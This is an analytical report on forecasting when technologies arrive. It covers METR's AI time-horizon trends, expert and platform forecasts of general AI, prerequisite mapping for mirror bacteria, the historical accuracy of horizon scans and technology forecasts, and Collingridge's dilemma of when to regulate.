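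The estimated doubling time depends on the period chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days, or about six and a half months, for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Four months is a common rule of thumb. If the doubling time is 89 days, a model's time horizon reaches 160 hours after 11 months, in January 2027. If it is four months, the date is May 2027, and if it is seven months, April 2028.

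The starting point is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The table gives the number of months from February 2026 for both ends of that interval and for the central estimate.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 160 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
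| 5 hours | 5.0 | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.7 | 11 months | 15 months | 26 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |

The dates run from June 2026 to January 2029, although every calculation assumes that growth stays exponential.

The interval was wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. A test needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

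The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR accepts that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023 and that of OpenAI's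 o1 was 40 minutes in December 2024, so the leading models passed through this easier range in under two years. Doubling times measured from 2023 or 2024 include some of that range, and may be too short to project forward.

Other errors matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

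### When the trend bends

An exponential trend can slow when whatever drives it runs out. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the 2026 figures, predicts such a slowdown for AI in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can multiply that spending quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

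The trend can also speed up if AI systems help to build their successors. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon then grows from 12 hours to 160 in 13 months instead of 15, a small difference. But the doubling times now add up to 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon by the middle of 2029. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, this happens after 80 months. METR's data are too noisy to distinguish a 5% speed-up from a 10% one, yet the resulting dates are more than three years apart. METR did find that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity in this way.

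More recent evidence suggests that AI progress has accelerated. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in previous years (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), at least on well-specified tests. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

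The second estimate is much harder to check than the first. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the source. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR may well be right, since it saw data that the economists did not. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

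### From test tasks to real work

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not show when the effects a planner cares about will arrive. For example, a 160-hour horizon would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a month. METR gives three reasons. First, its estimates of how long people take on the tasks are closer to the times of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project. Second, its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Third, its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, because a computer must be able to mark the answers. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other people or AI agents to coordinate or compete with, and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing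 from the graph about whether AI will transform the economy. This goes too far, since AI's success in real work has also been rising, but METR describes the tasks in much the same way as he does.

Reliability is another problem. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. The rate is also an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company can use such a model if it can tell beforehand which tasks fall into which group, or check the work cheaply afterwards.

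OpenAI has published figures on its own research since September 2026. The November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

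Naam uses the same figures to argue that forecasters are badly wrong. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, AI manages research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart would predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long, and he finds that the gap is growing. But the gap looks especially large at 80%, because real tasks often fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as vague instructions. At around 50%, OpenAI's agents handle tasks of two to four hours, against at least 16 hours on METR's tests, which is still a gap of four to eight times or more. Progress also looks faster at this level. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

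A planner who cares about real research can start from OpenAI's figures instead. Going from three hours in October 2026 to 160 hours takes 5.7 doublings. That would happen in March 2028 if each doubling takes 89 days, September 2028 if it takes four months, and February 2030 if it takes seven months. Changing the type of task delays the forecast by 14 to 22 months.

METR has also begun to test messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Coding may therefore keep improving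 on schedule while the judgement needed to direct research lags behind, so forecasters can't use one trend line to estimate when both will arrive.

### Listing what is still missing

Some technologies have no past trend to extrapolate. Mirror bacteria, for example, would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life, and nobody has made even a primitive version. Scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them.

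Forecasters can instead list what researchers would have to achieve first, estimate how long each step would take, and work out which steps must wait for others. They then add up the times for steps that must happen in order, counting only the slowest of any steps that different teams can take at the same time. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has invited forecasters to support a project of this kind, which aims to map the likely technical and economic pathways to mirror life and the bottlenecks along them.

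This method needs specialists who know the field well enough to notice what is missing. People tend to leave out steps that nobody has tried yet, which makes the estimated date too early. They can also overlook a shortcut that makes a difficult step unnecessary, which makes the date too late. And they often treat the steps as independent. If five prerequisites each have a 70% chance of being met within 20 years and are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they all depend on the same thing, such as funding or better research software, the chance could be close to 70%. Specialists who agree on the probability of each step can therefore reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of four.

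In 2024, the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in *Science* judged that the ability to create them was probably at least a decade away. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Glickstein and colleagues at RAND, said that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to 30 years. The estimates are compatible because "at least a decade" has no upper limit. Counting from publication, the earliest date moved from 2034 to 2036. This may be because there was little progress in those two years, or because ten years is a convenient round number. Anyone using an estimate like "a decade away" should convert it to a calendar year and note when it was written.

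A twenty-year range is reasonable for mirror bacteria. Making them would take large investments as well as technical breakthroughs, so the date depends on whether anyone funds the work. Researchers who expect a well-funded programme will give an earlier date than those who expect little funding, even if they agree about the science. Forecasters may also disagree on how much AI and automated laboratories will speed up biology. Some may be estimating when a determined group could first succeed, and others when somebody probably will. Biosecurity planners need the earlier date, because that is when the threat could first appear.

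The RAND initiative also asks about nearer-term events, such as whether American, European or British agencies will classify mirror biology under dual-use oversight by the end of 2030. These questions help to show whether anyone is likely to restrict the work, though not when the technology will arrive. Forecasters will also learn whether they were right.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys are useful when experts know things that no dataset contains. A survey must define the event precisely and sample people whose opinions are informative. People who are good at building a technology may not be good at predicting when it will arrive, and the wording of a question can affect the answers more than the respondents' beliefs do.

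*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an extreme case from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116. The two dates should be close together because occupations are made up of tasks, but they are 69 years apart.

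Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from many people and let them revise their answers as news arrives. They work best on questions that will have a clear answer soon, because forecasters can then learn from their mistakes and organisers can see who forecasts well. A question about 2045 offers neither benefit. Platforms also use exact criteria so that answers can be checked, but these criteria may not match what people care about.

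In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting platforms, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first question requires a single system that passes a fairly easy conversation test, does well on two written tests and learns an old video game. The second requires a harder conversation test and the physical skill to assemble a model car, among other things. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Many probably answered both, so most of the four-year difference must come from the definitions.

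The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its paper, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier questions. People often overlook that assumption. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert thinks AGI will probably not exist by 2050.

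The AI Futures Project, a small group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects it far sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's update after METR's report on Anthropic. All its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

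| Source | Forecast made | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | November 2026 | AI takes over AI research | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
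| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | AI better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

Definitions explain much of this spread, but not the most important gap. Automating all white-collar work is about as demanding as beating strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, yet AI Futures puts the chance before 2028 at around one half, while the median forecast from the institute's experts is 2050. The institute surveyed its panel months before METR's report, which was the main reason Eli Lifland of AI Futures moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. But the same three-year shift would only bring the institute's median forward to 2047.

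The rest is real disagreement, mainly about whether AI will soon speed up its own development and whether success on tests carries over to harder work. AI Futures sees "research taste", the skill of choosing good ideas to pursue, as the main thing models still lack. METR's test of evaluation design measures something close to this skill, and its results so far support the sceptics.

A planner shouldn't give too much weight to agreement among the people who expect AI soonest. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which many people shortened their forecasts within weeks of the same heavily redacted report. Five people who revised their forecasts in response to one report provide much less evidence than five who each found something different. Mowshowitz, who belongs to the same community and takes the danger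 very seriously, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

AI Futures has also revised its forecasts quickly. Its December 2025 model gave May 2031 as the typical date for a system that could largely automate coding, according to Isshiki's Japanese article *Will AGI Come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?* (2026). Eleven months later, the group expected a more capable system in 2027. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a plan that relied on 2031 alone would have lost four years of preparation time.

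### Turning estimates into a range

The planner first has to choose an event that would require a response. For a rule on automated AI research, the event might be an AI succeeding at half of the month-long research projects it is given. A rule on job losses would need an event that covers far more occupations.

The next step is to use each source to estimate the probability that the event happens by each of several years, and then average the probabilities for each year. Averaging the dates instead is misleading. If one group expects white-collar automation around the end of 2027 and another around 2050, the average is 2039, a year neither group predicted.

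Suppose a planner gives 25% weight to AI Futures and 75% to the institute's experts. AI Futures' estimate for the end of 2027 is around 50%. The slower group's probability for such an early date must be low, so assume 2%. The combined chance is then:

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 2% = 14%

The planner's probability of arrival by the end of 2050 is about 55%, assuming AI Futures would be nearly certain by then and the institute's typical expert is at 40%. The planner's median is therefore in the late 2040s, but someone who reads only the median would miss the one-in-seven chance of arrival by the end of 2027. Even a planner who gives AI Futures only 10% weight gets about a 7% chance by that date.

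Three dates are usually enough for a plan: those by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. With the 25% weight, the 10% date for AGI falls before the end of 2027. The 90% date falls after 2100, because the typical expert gives a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. For mirror bacteria, RAND gives a range of 2036 to 2056, without probabilities. A careful planner would allow some chance that they arrive earlier, since lists of prerequisites can miss shortcuts, and a larger chance that they arrive later or never.

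The early date matters most for deciding when to begin preparing. The late date shows how long a rule might have to stay in force before anyone needs it, which is a reason to choose measures that require little upkeep.

Planners should also write down what would change the range. For AI, they could bring the dates forward if METR's staff start to find AI-designed evaluations useful, or if success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks passes 50%. They could move the dates back if progress on both stalls for six months while spending keeps rising. For mirror bacteria, a large new research programme, or a decision by the main funders not to pay for the work, would matter more than another year of discussion. AI forecasts have moved by years within months, so an annual review is too infrequent for AI, though probably frequent enough for mirror bacteria.

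## How accurate scans and technology forecasts have been

How much planners should trust a range of dates depends on how accurate similar estimates have been. Judging a horizon scan also means checking whether it named something that later became important and whether anyone acted on it. A scan can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The 2017 bioengineering scan correctly identified vaccine platforms for pandemics, but predicted they would arrive much later than they did.

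Hardly anyone checks how accurate scans and technology forecasts have been. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article by practising futurists, gives some of the reasons. Clients decide whether to act at about the time they receive a forecast, so how it turns out years later makes little difference to them. Many forecasts are also confidential.

### Did scans pick the right issues?

Ten years after the first global conservation scan, held in 2009, its organisers reviewed what had happened to each of its 15 topics. They counted mentions in scientific papers and the news before and after the scan, and scored how much each topic's importance had changed. Their paper, *Ten Years On*, concludes that five topics had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. The five with widespread effects include microplastic pollution, synthetic meat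 and the use of mobile devices to collect environmental data.

Some of these issues were not widely known at the time. The organisers surveyed 12 conservation organisations in 2010, and *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* reports that 77% had not heard of microplastics as an issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. (The percentages fit 13 replies better than 12.) Kemp and colleagues say the conservation scans identified both issues about six years before they caught public attention, roughly the warning scanners hope to give.

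The result is encouraging, but the organisers assessed their own scan and had nothing to compare it with. Scientists publish more papers every year, so mentions of most topics rise. The scan may also have caused some of the mentions by publicising its topics. The organisers could have compared the chosen topics with the candidates that the 2009 panel rejected. If two-thirds of those had also grown in importance, the panel would have done little better than picking at random from its own long list. Nobody has systematically looked for important issues that the scan missed.

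### Did forecasts come true on time?

Kemp and colleagues defend the Delphi technique by citing a long-term study of health care in which, they say, the experts were right on 14 of 18 issues. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes the same study but gives the figure as 13. The study began in 1981 with 18 possible developments in mental health care, of which nine were expected to happen and nine were not. Random guessing would get 13 or more right only about 5% of the time, so the panel probably knew something. But random guessing is a weak comparison, because if most of the developments never happened, a person who answered "no" to everything could have done just as well.

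In another long-term check, *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. In *Delphi Critique* (1975), Sackman had already criticised the technique for vague questions and snap judgements, and found that in most cases the opinions of experts and laymen were indistinguishable. One good result and one bad one are too few to establish how reliable the technique is over decades.

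Reviews of larger collections of forecasts seem to disagree widely. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) checked predictions that gave a year for some event. About 38% of predictions for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. Kott and Perconti put the accuracy of military forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead at 76%.

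Much of this gap probably comes from differences in scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology was available by 2020, so one that arrived in 1999 also counted.

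Kott and Perconti took 81 statements from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel by an American intelligence officer. They had already dropped the statements that were too vague to mark and removed the caveats from the rest, so that "possible, if research goes well" became a plain prediction. Ten senior US Army scientists marked the statements from 0 to 1, each judging only those in their own fields, so every statement got between four and ten marks. A statement counted as entirely true if a tested system existed anywhere in the world, a company was selling one, or an army was using one experimentally. The marking took place about two years before the forecasts' deadline, which would count against a forecast of something that arrived in 2019 and in favour of a forecast that laser weapons would not be available.

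Kott and Perconti also use an even more lenient measure, which counts a statement as right if it pointed towards research that had advanced and was still attracting investment. By this measure, 89% of the statements were right, but a 1970 forecast of commercial fusion power by 2000 would also count as right. In their later summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. The figure varies too much with the definition to be useful alone.

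Comparisons within a review are more trustworthy, because every forecast is scored the same way. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and armour. Richard Albright found a similar gap when he checked 100 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn's 1967 book. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, against fewer than half in other fields. Coefficient Giving considers his method reasonable. Fye and colleagues also found computing and robotics easier to forecast. Albright suggests that computers were already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Biosecurity planners rarely have such a trend, and Kott and Perconti left biological weapons out of their review.

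Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on quantitative methods were the most accurate, but that more of the events experts predicted eventually happened. They conclude that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This supports using an expert panel to choose the issues and, where data exist, quantitative methods to estimate their timing. Quantitative methods may have been more accurate partly because people tend to use them where there is already a good trend. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so a planner can't correct them by adding a few years to every date.

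### Why long-range forecasts are hard to mark

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted better evidence on forecasts of ten years or more, so it commissioned a follow-up to the work of Fye and colleagues. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out to check at least 400 such forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. He explains in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which often gives odd results.

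How accurate a forecast appears can depend heavily on how its error is measured. One of the forecasts, made in 1972, was that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was only 3% too high. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overstated the rise by about a quarter. Measured by timing, it was about five years early, which would count as a success under the 30% rule because the forecast looked 28 years ahead.

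That forecast contained a number, but others used vaguer terms. One, from 1964, was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions.

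The forecasters also usually didn't say how confident they were. Having half of one's predictions come true is a good record if each was given a 50% chance, but a terrible one if each was given 90%. Predictions also vary in difficulty, and anyone can be right every time by making easy ones, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. To judge skill, a reviewer needs to know how a simple method, such as extending a trend or polling educated non-experts, would have done on the same questions. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons were usually unavailable.

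The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems, but they mainly cover much shorter periods. Most questions in his Good Judgment Project closed within six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at putting the right answer above 50%. Superforecasters were much better, and did about as well at a year as at four months. Muehlhauser says their accuracy might therefore decline fairly slowly over longer periods, though the data can't confirm this. Tetlock has said that in his earlier research, the accuracy of experts fell towards chance for predictions five years ahead. Muehlhauser agrees that accuracy fell, but found the decline smaller than he had expected.

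In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, describes a simpler test, in which he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three had thought seriously about technology and were famous for their fiction, whereas people who defend futurism tend to pick forecasters who became famous for being right. Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 got admiring press coverage when the date arrived, but Kott and Perconti knew of nobody who had counted the hits and misses.

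*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports that the three writers' non-fiction predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". This counts against the view that long-range forecasting is hopeless. But three writers are a small sample, and because they gave no probabilities, their record can't show whether a planner should trust a forecast that a technology has a 30% chance of arriving by 2040.

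### The bioengineering lists against events

Enough time has passed to compare some entries from the 2017 and 2020 bioengineering scans with events.

| Issue | Expected to matter | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | 2017 list: within 5 years | He Jiankui announced the births of edited babies in November 2018 |
| Enhanced photosynthesis in crops | 2017 list: within 5 years | By early 2019, researchers had reported about 20% more biomass in field conditions |
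| Platform technologies against pandemics | 2017 list: beyond 10 years | Regulators authorised COVID-19 vaccines built on such platforms in December 2020 |
| Designing proteins by function | 2020 list: within 5 years | By 2023, AI models could design proteins to bind to chosen targets |
| Pig organs for transplant | 2020 list: beyond 10 years | Surgeons gave a living patient a heart from a gene-edited pig in January 2022 |
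| Mirror life | On neither list | Scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Science* in December 2024 |

Protein design is the clearest success. The 2020 panel noticed that machine learning was getting better at predicting protein structures, and expected this to make design much easier. It also warned that the same methods could help people make toxins. Genome editing was also a correct choice, but a safe one by 2017. Whether the pig-organ date was accurate depends on what "relevant" means. It looks far too late for the first transplant, but could still be right for routine treatment.

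The panel badly misjudged when vaccine platforms would mature. A health ministry that trusted the 2017 list would have put them behind 15 other issues, three years before it needed them. Kemp and colleagues mention in 2020 that the topic had "taken on particular significance" but not that the panel had expected it to take more than a decade. The other developments they describe from the list are also successes. When a reviewer asked which of the 2017 issues had come into effect, they replied that a comprehensive answer would need its own method and paper. That is fair, but it means nobody has counted the failures. The six rows above can't give an accuracy rate, because they cover the most conspicuous events and leave out 35 of the 40 listed issues.

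The 2017 panel made a different kind of error with mirror life. It rejected xenobiology, the broader field that includes mirror life, as too distant or difficult. RAND's range of ten to 30 years suggests that the panel was right about the distance. But the possible harm is so great that scientists now want to act decades ahead, and a single score that combines plausibility, novelty and impact can hide such a case. Kemp and colleagues published all 83 of the 2020 candidates with the anonymous score sheets. A full review could use these to check whether nobody proposed a missing issue or the panel voted it down. The organisers should recruit different people if nobody proposed it, and change the scoring if the panel voted it down.

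### AI forecasts have missed in both directions

Experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a 2026 score of 14% on a hard coding benchmark, but a model has already scored 33%.

Extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI models can complete, worked only for forecasters who gave more weight to the recent data than to the whole series. OpenAI's o1 could manage tasks of about 40 minutes in December 2024, and METR's long-run trend at the time was a doubling every seven months. This implied a horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026. METR then measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval that started at 5 hours. A doubling every four months, which fitted the newest models better, would have predicted about 7.5 hours, well inside the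 interval.

Some leading AI researchers have predicted advances too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Five years later, software was good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals still needed radiologists to handle unusual cases, work with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes.

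These examples suggest that experts now tend to forecast test scores too cautiously, while enthusiasts are too quick to assume that a good score will change a profession. The evidence is weak, because people remember the most embarrassing forecasts and comment more on benchmarks when the results are surprising. The AI Futures Project's large revisions don't show how accurate its forecasts are, because they record changes of mind rather than outcomes. The forecasts will be a much better test once their dates arrive, provided the group and its critics agree beforehand on what would count as a correct forecast.

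### Did anyone act?

Influence is harder to establish than accuracy. *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice* says the annual conservation scans helped inform strategic planning at Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC). In the Applied Ecologists Blog post *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), the scans' organisers repeat a remark that their work could be "the most effective NERC funding ever". They add that many participants would agree, though participants are not neutral judges.

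The survey of conservation organisations found that awareness of all 15 topics had risen by 2018, and that involvement had risen most for microplastics and mobile sensing. But newspapers had covered microplastics heavily by then, so the organisations would have heard about them without a scan. Researchers may not follow a published list, either. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that some questions that people considered highly relevant, including several on freshwater ecosystems and the effects of conservation work, had received few review articles in a decade. Officials also combine advice from many sources without recording where each idea came from, though Australia's rule on used oyster equipment is a rare exception.

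### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If people do act, they can make an accurate warning look wrong. Suppose a scanner issues ten warnings, each with a 50% chance of coming true if nobody responds. Governments respond to five of them and cut the chance in those cases to 10%. The expected number of disasters falls from five to three:

5 × 50% + 5 × 10% = 3

A reviewer who compares the original 50% estimate with the three disasters in ten that occurred would call the scanner alarmist, even though every estimate was right. Warnings that prevent more disasters make the forecasting record look worse. The scientists who raised the alarm about mirror life in 2024 will face this problem if funders refuse to pay for the research and nobody ever makes a mirror bacterium.

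Any forecaster whose prediction fails can also claim that the warning prevented the outcome. Heinz von Foerster's doomsday calculation was wrong because birth rates fell. Forecasts like his may have encouraged governments to promote family planning, but rising incomes, schooling for girls and better contraception would probably have lowered birth rates anyway. We can't test what would have happened without the warnings.

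Scanners can reduce this problem by giving two probabilities, one if governments carry on as before and another if they take a named step. Reviewers then score the forecast that matches what governments did. The other forecast can't be tested, but the scanner can no longer claim afterwards that some unspecified response prevented the harm. Reviewers can also check forecasts of developments that come before any harm. For example, a ban on releasing mirror bacteria wouldn't stop scientists from making mirror enzymes, so a forecast about the enzymes would still be a fair test.

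### Records that would allow a fair test

Each issue on a list can be marked only if it is tied to a dated event that a stranger could check. "Mirror life becomes relevant" is too vague and should be replaced with something like "by the end of 2040, a laboratory reports a mirror cell that can reproduce". Where a precise event would miss the point, the organisers can appoint judges in advance. Muehlhauser cites a Metaculus question on whether a disputed form of nuclear energy would prove effective before 2019. It named two people to decide whether the evidence was convincing, and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed.

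Panellists should then give each event a probability, which reviewers can mark with a Brier score. This is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose about 70% of the issues on earlier lists came to matter, and seven of the ten on a new list do too. Someone who knew only the base rate and gave every issue 70% would score:

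0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Suppose the panel instead gave 90% to five issues, all of which came to matter, and 50% to the other five, of which two did. It would score:

(5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.5²) ÷ 10 = 0.13

The panel's score is 38% lower, so the panel could tell the more likely issues from the less likely ones. Readers couldn't have seen this from an ordinary list, which would show only that seven out of ten issues came to matter.

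The organisers should have the rejected candidates marked too, and each review should look for important developments that nobody proposed. An outsider should do the marking, and the organisers should set aside money for it at the start, because forecasters have little reason to be careful if they don't expect anyone to check. To measure the scan's influence, officials would need to record their plans before reading it and any changes they make afterwards.

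Even people who care about accuracy find it difficult to write forecasts that can be scored. Muehlhauser says that Open Philanthropy's staff often wrote forecasts quickly while assessing grants, and that many were too imprecise to score. A panel that meets every three years has more time to make its forecasts precise. The ten-year period for the 2017 bioengineering list ends in 2027, so someone could still write scoring rules for its unresolved issues before the outcomes are known.

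## How to decide when to act

Even a good forecast gives only a range of dates, so a government often has to decide whether to start work on a rule without knowing if it has three years or thirty. It may restrict the wrong thing if it acts early, but if it waits, companies and their customers may come to depend on the technology and resist change. This is the control dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

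### Collingridge's remedy and its critics

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, so many other things depended on the car that control had become, in Collingridge's words, "costly and slow".

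Collingridge did not believe that anyone could predict a new technology's effects well enough to escape the dilemma, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. They should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo it before it does much damage. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he considered danger signs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A country with many small power stations can abandon a bad design more easily than one with a few enormous ones. Collingridge also noticed that planners can trap themselves. They build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers use the extra electricity, and the planners conclude that they were right to build.

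Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and that nobody can estimate early on how much. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution, because they had neither the foresight nor the instruments. A developer can't spend everything on detecting mistakes, and deciding how much to spend requires some prediction of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy advises people who know little about a technology to develop several versions and make sure that some are easy to correct. This is sensible, and even rough probabilities help people choose among the versions.

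Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge but find other gaps. He wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in it, yet he did not explain how to identify them in advance or how to stop powerful interests from outweighing them. His preference for small steps also fits badly with problems such as climate change, which call for large and rapid changes.

Parson (2016) argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the dilemma has been less severe in practice than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for instance, may emit pollutants that regulators already understand. The hardest cases have involved unfamiliar ways of doing harm, sometimes from old products. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. Planners should therefore consider how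 well scientists understand the possible harm, as well as how new the technology is.

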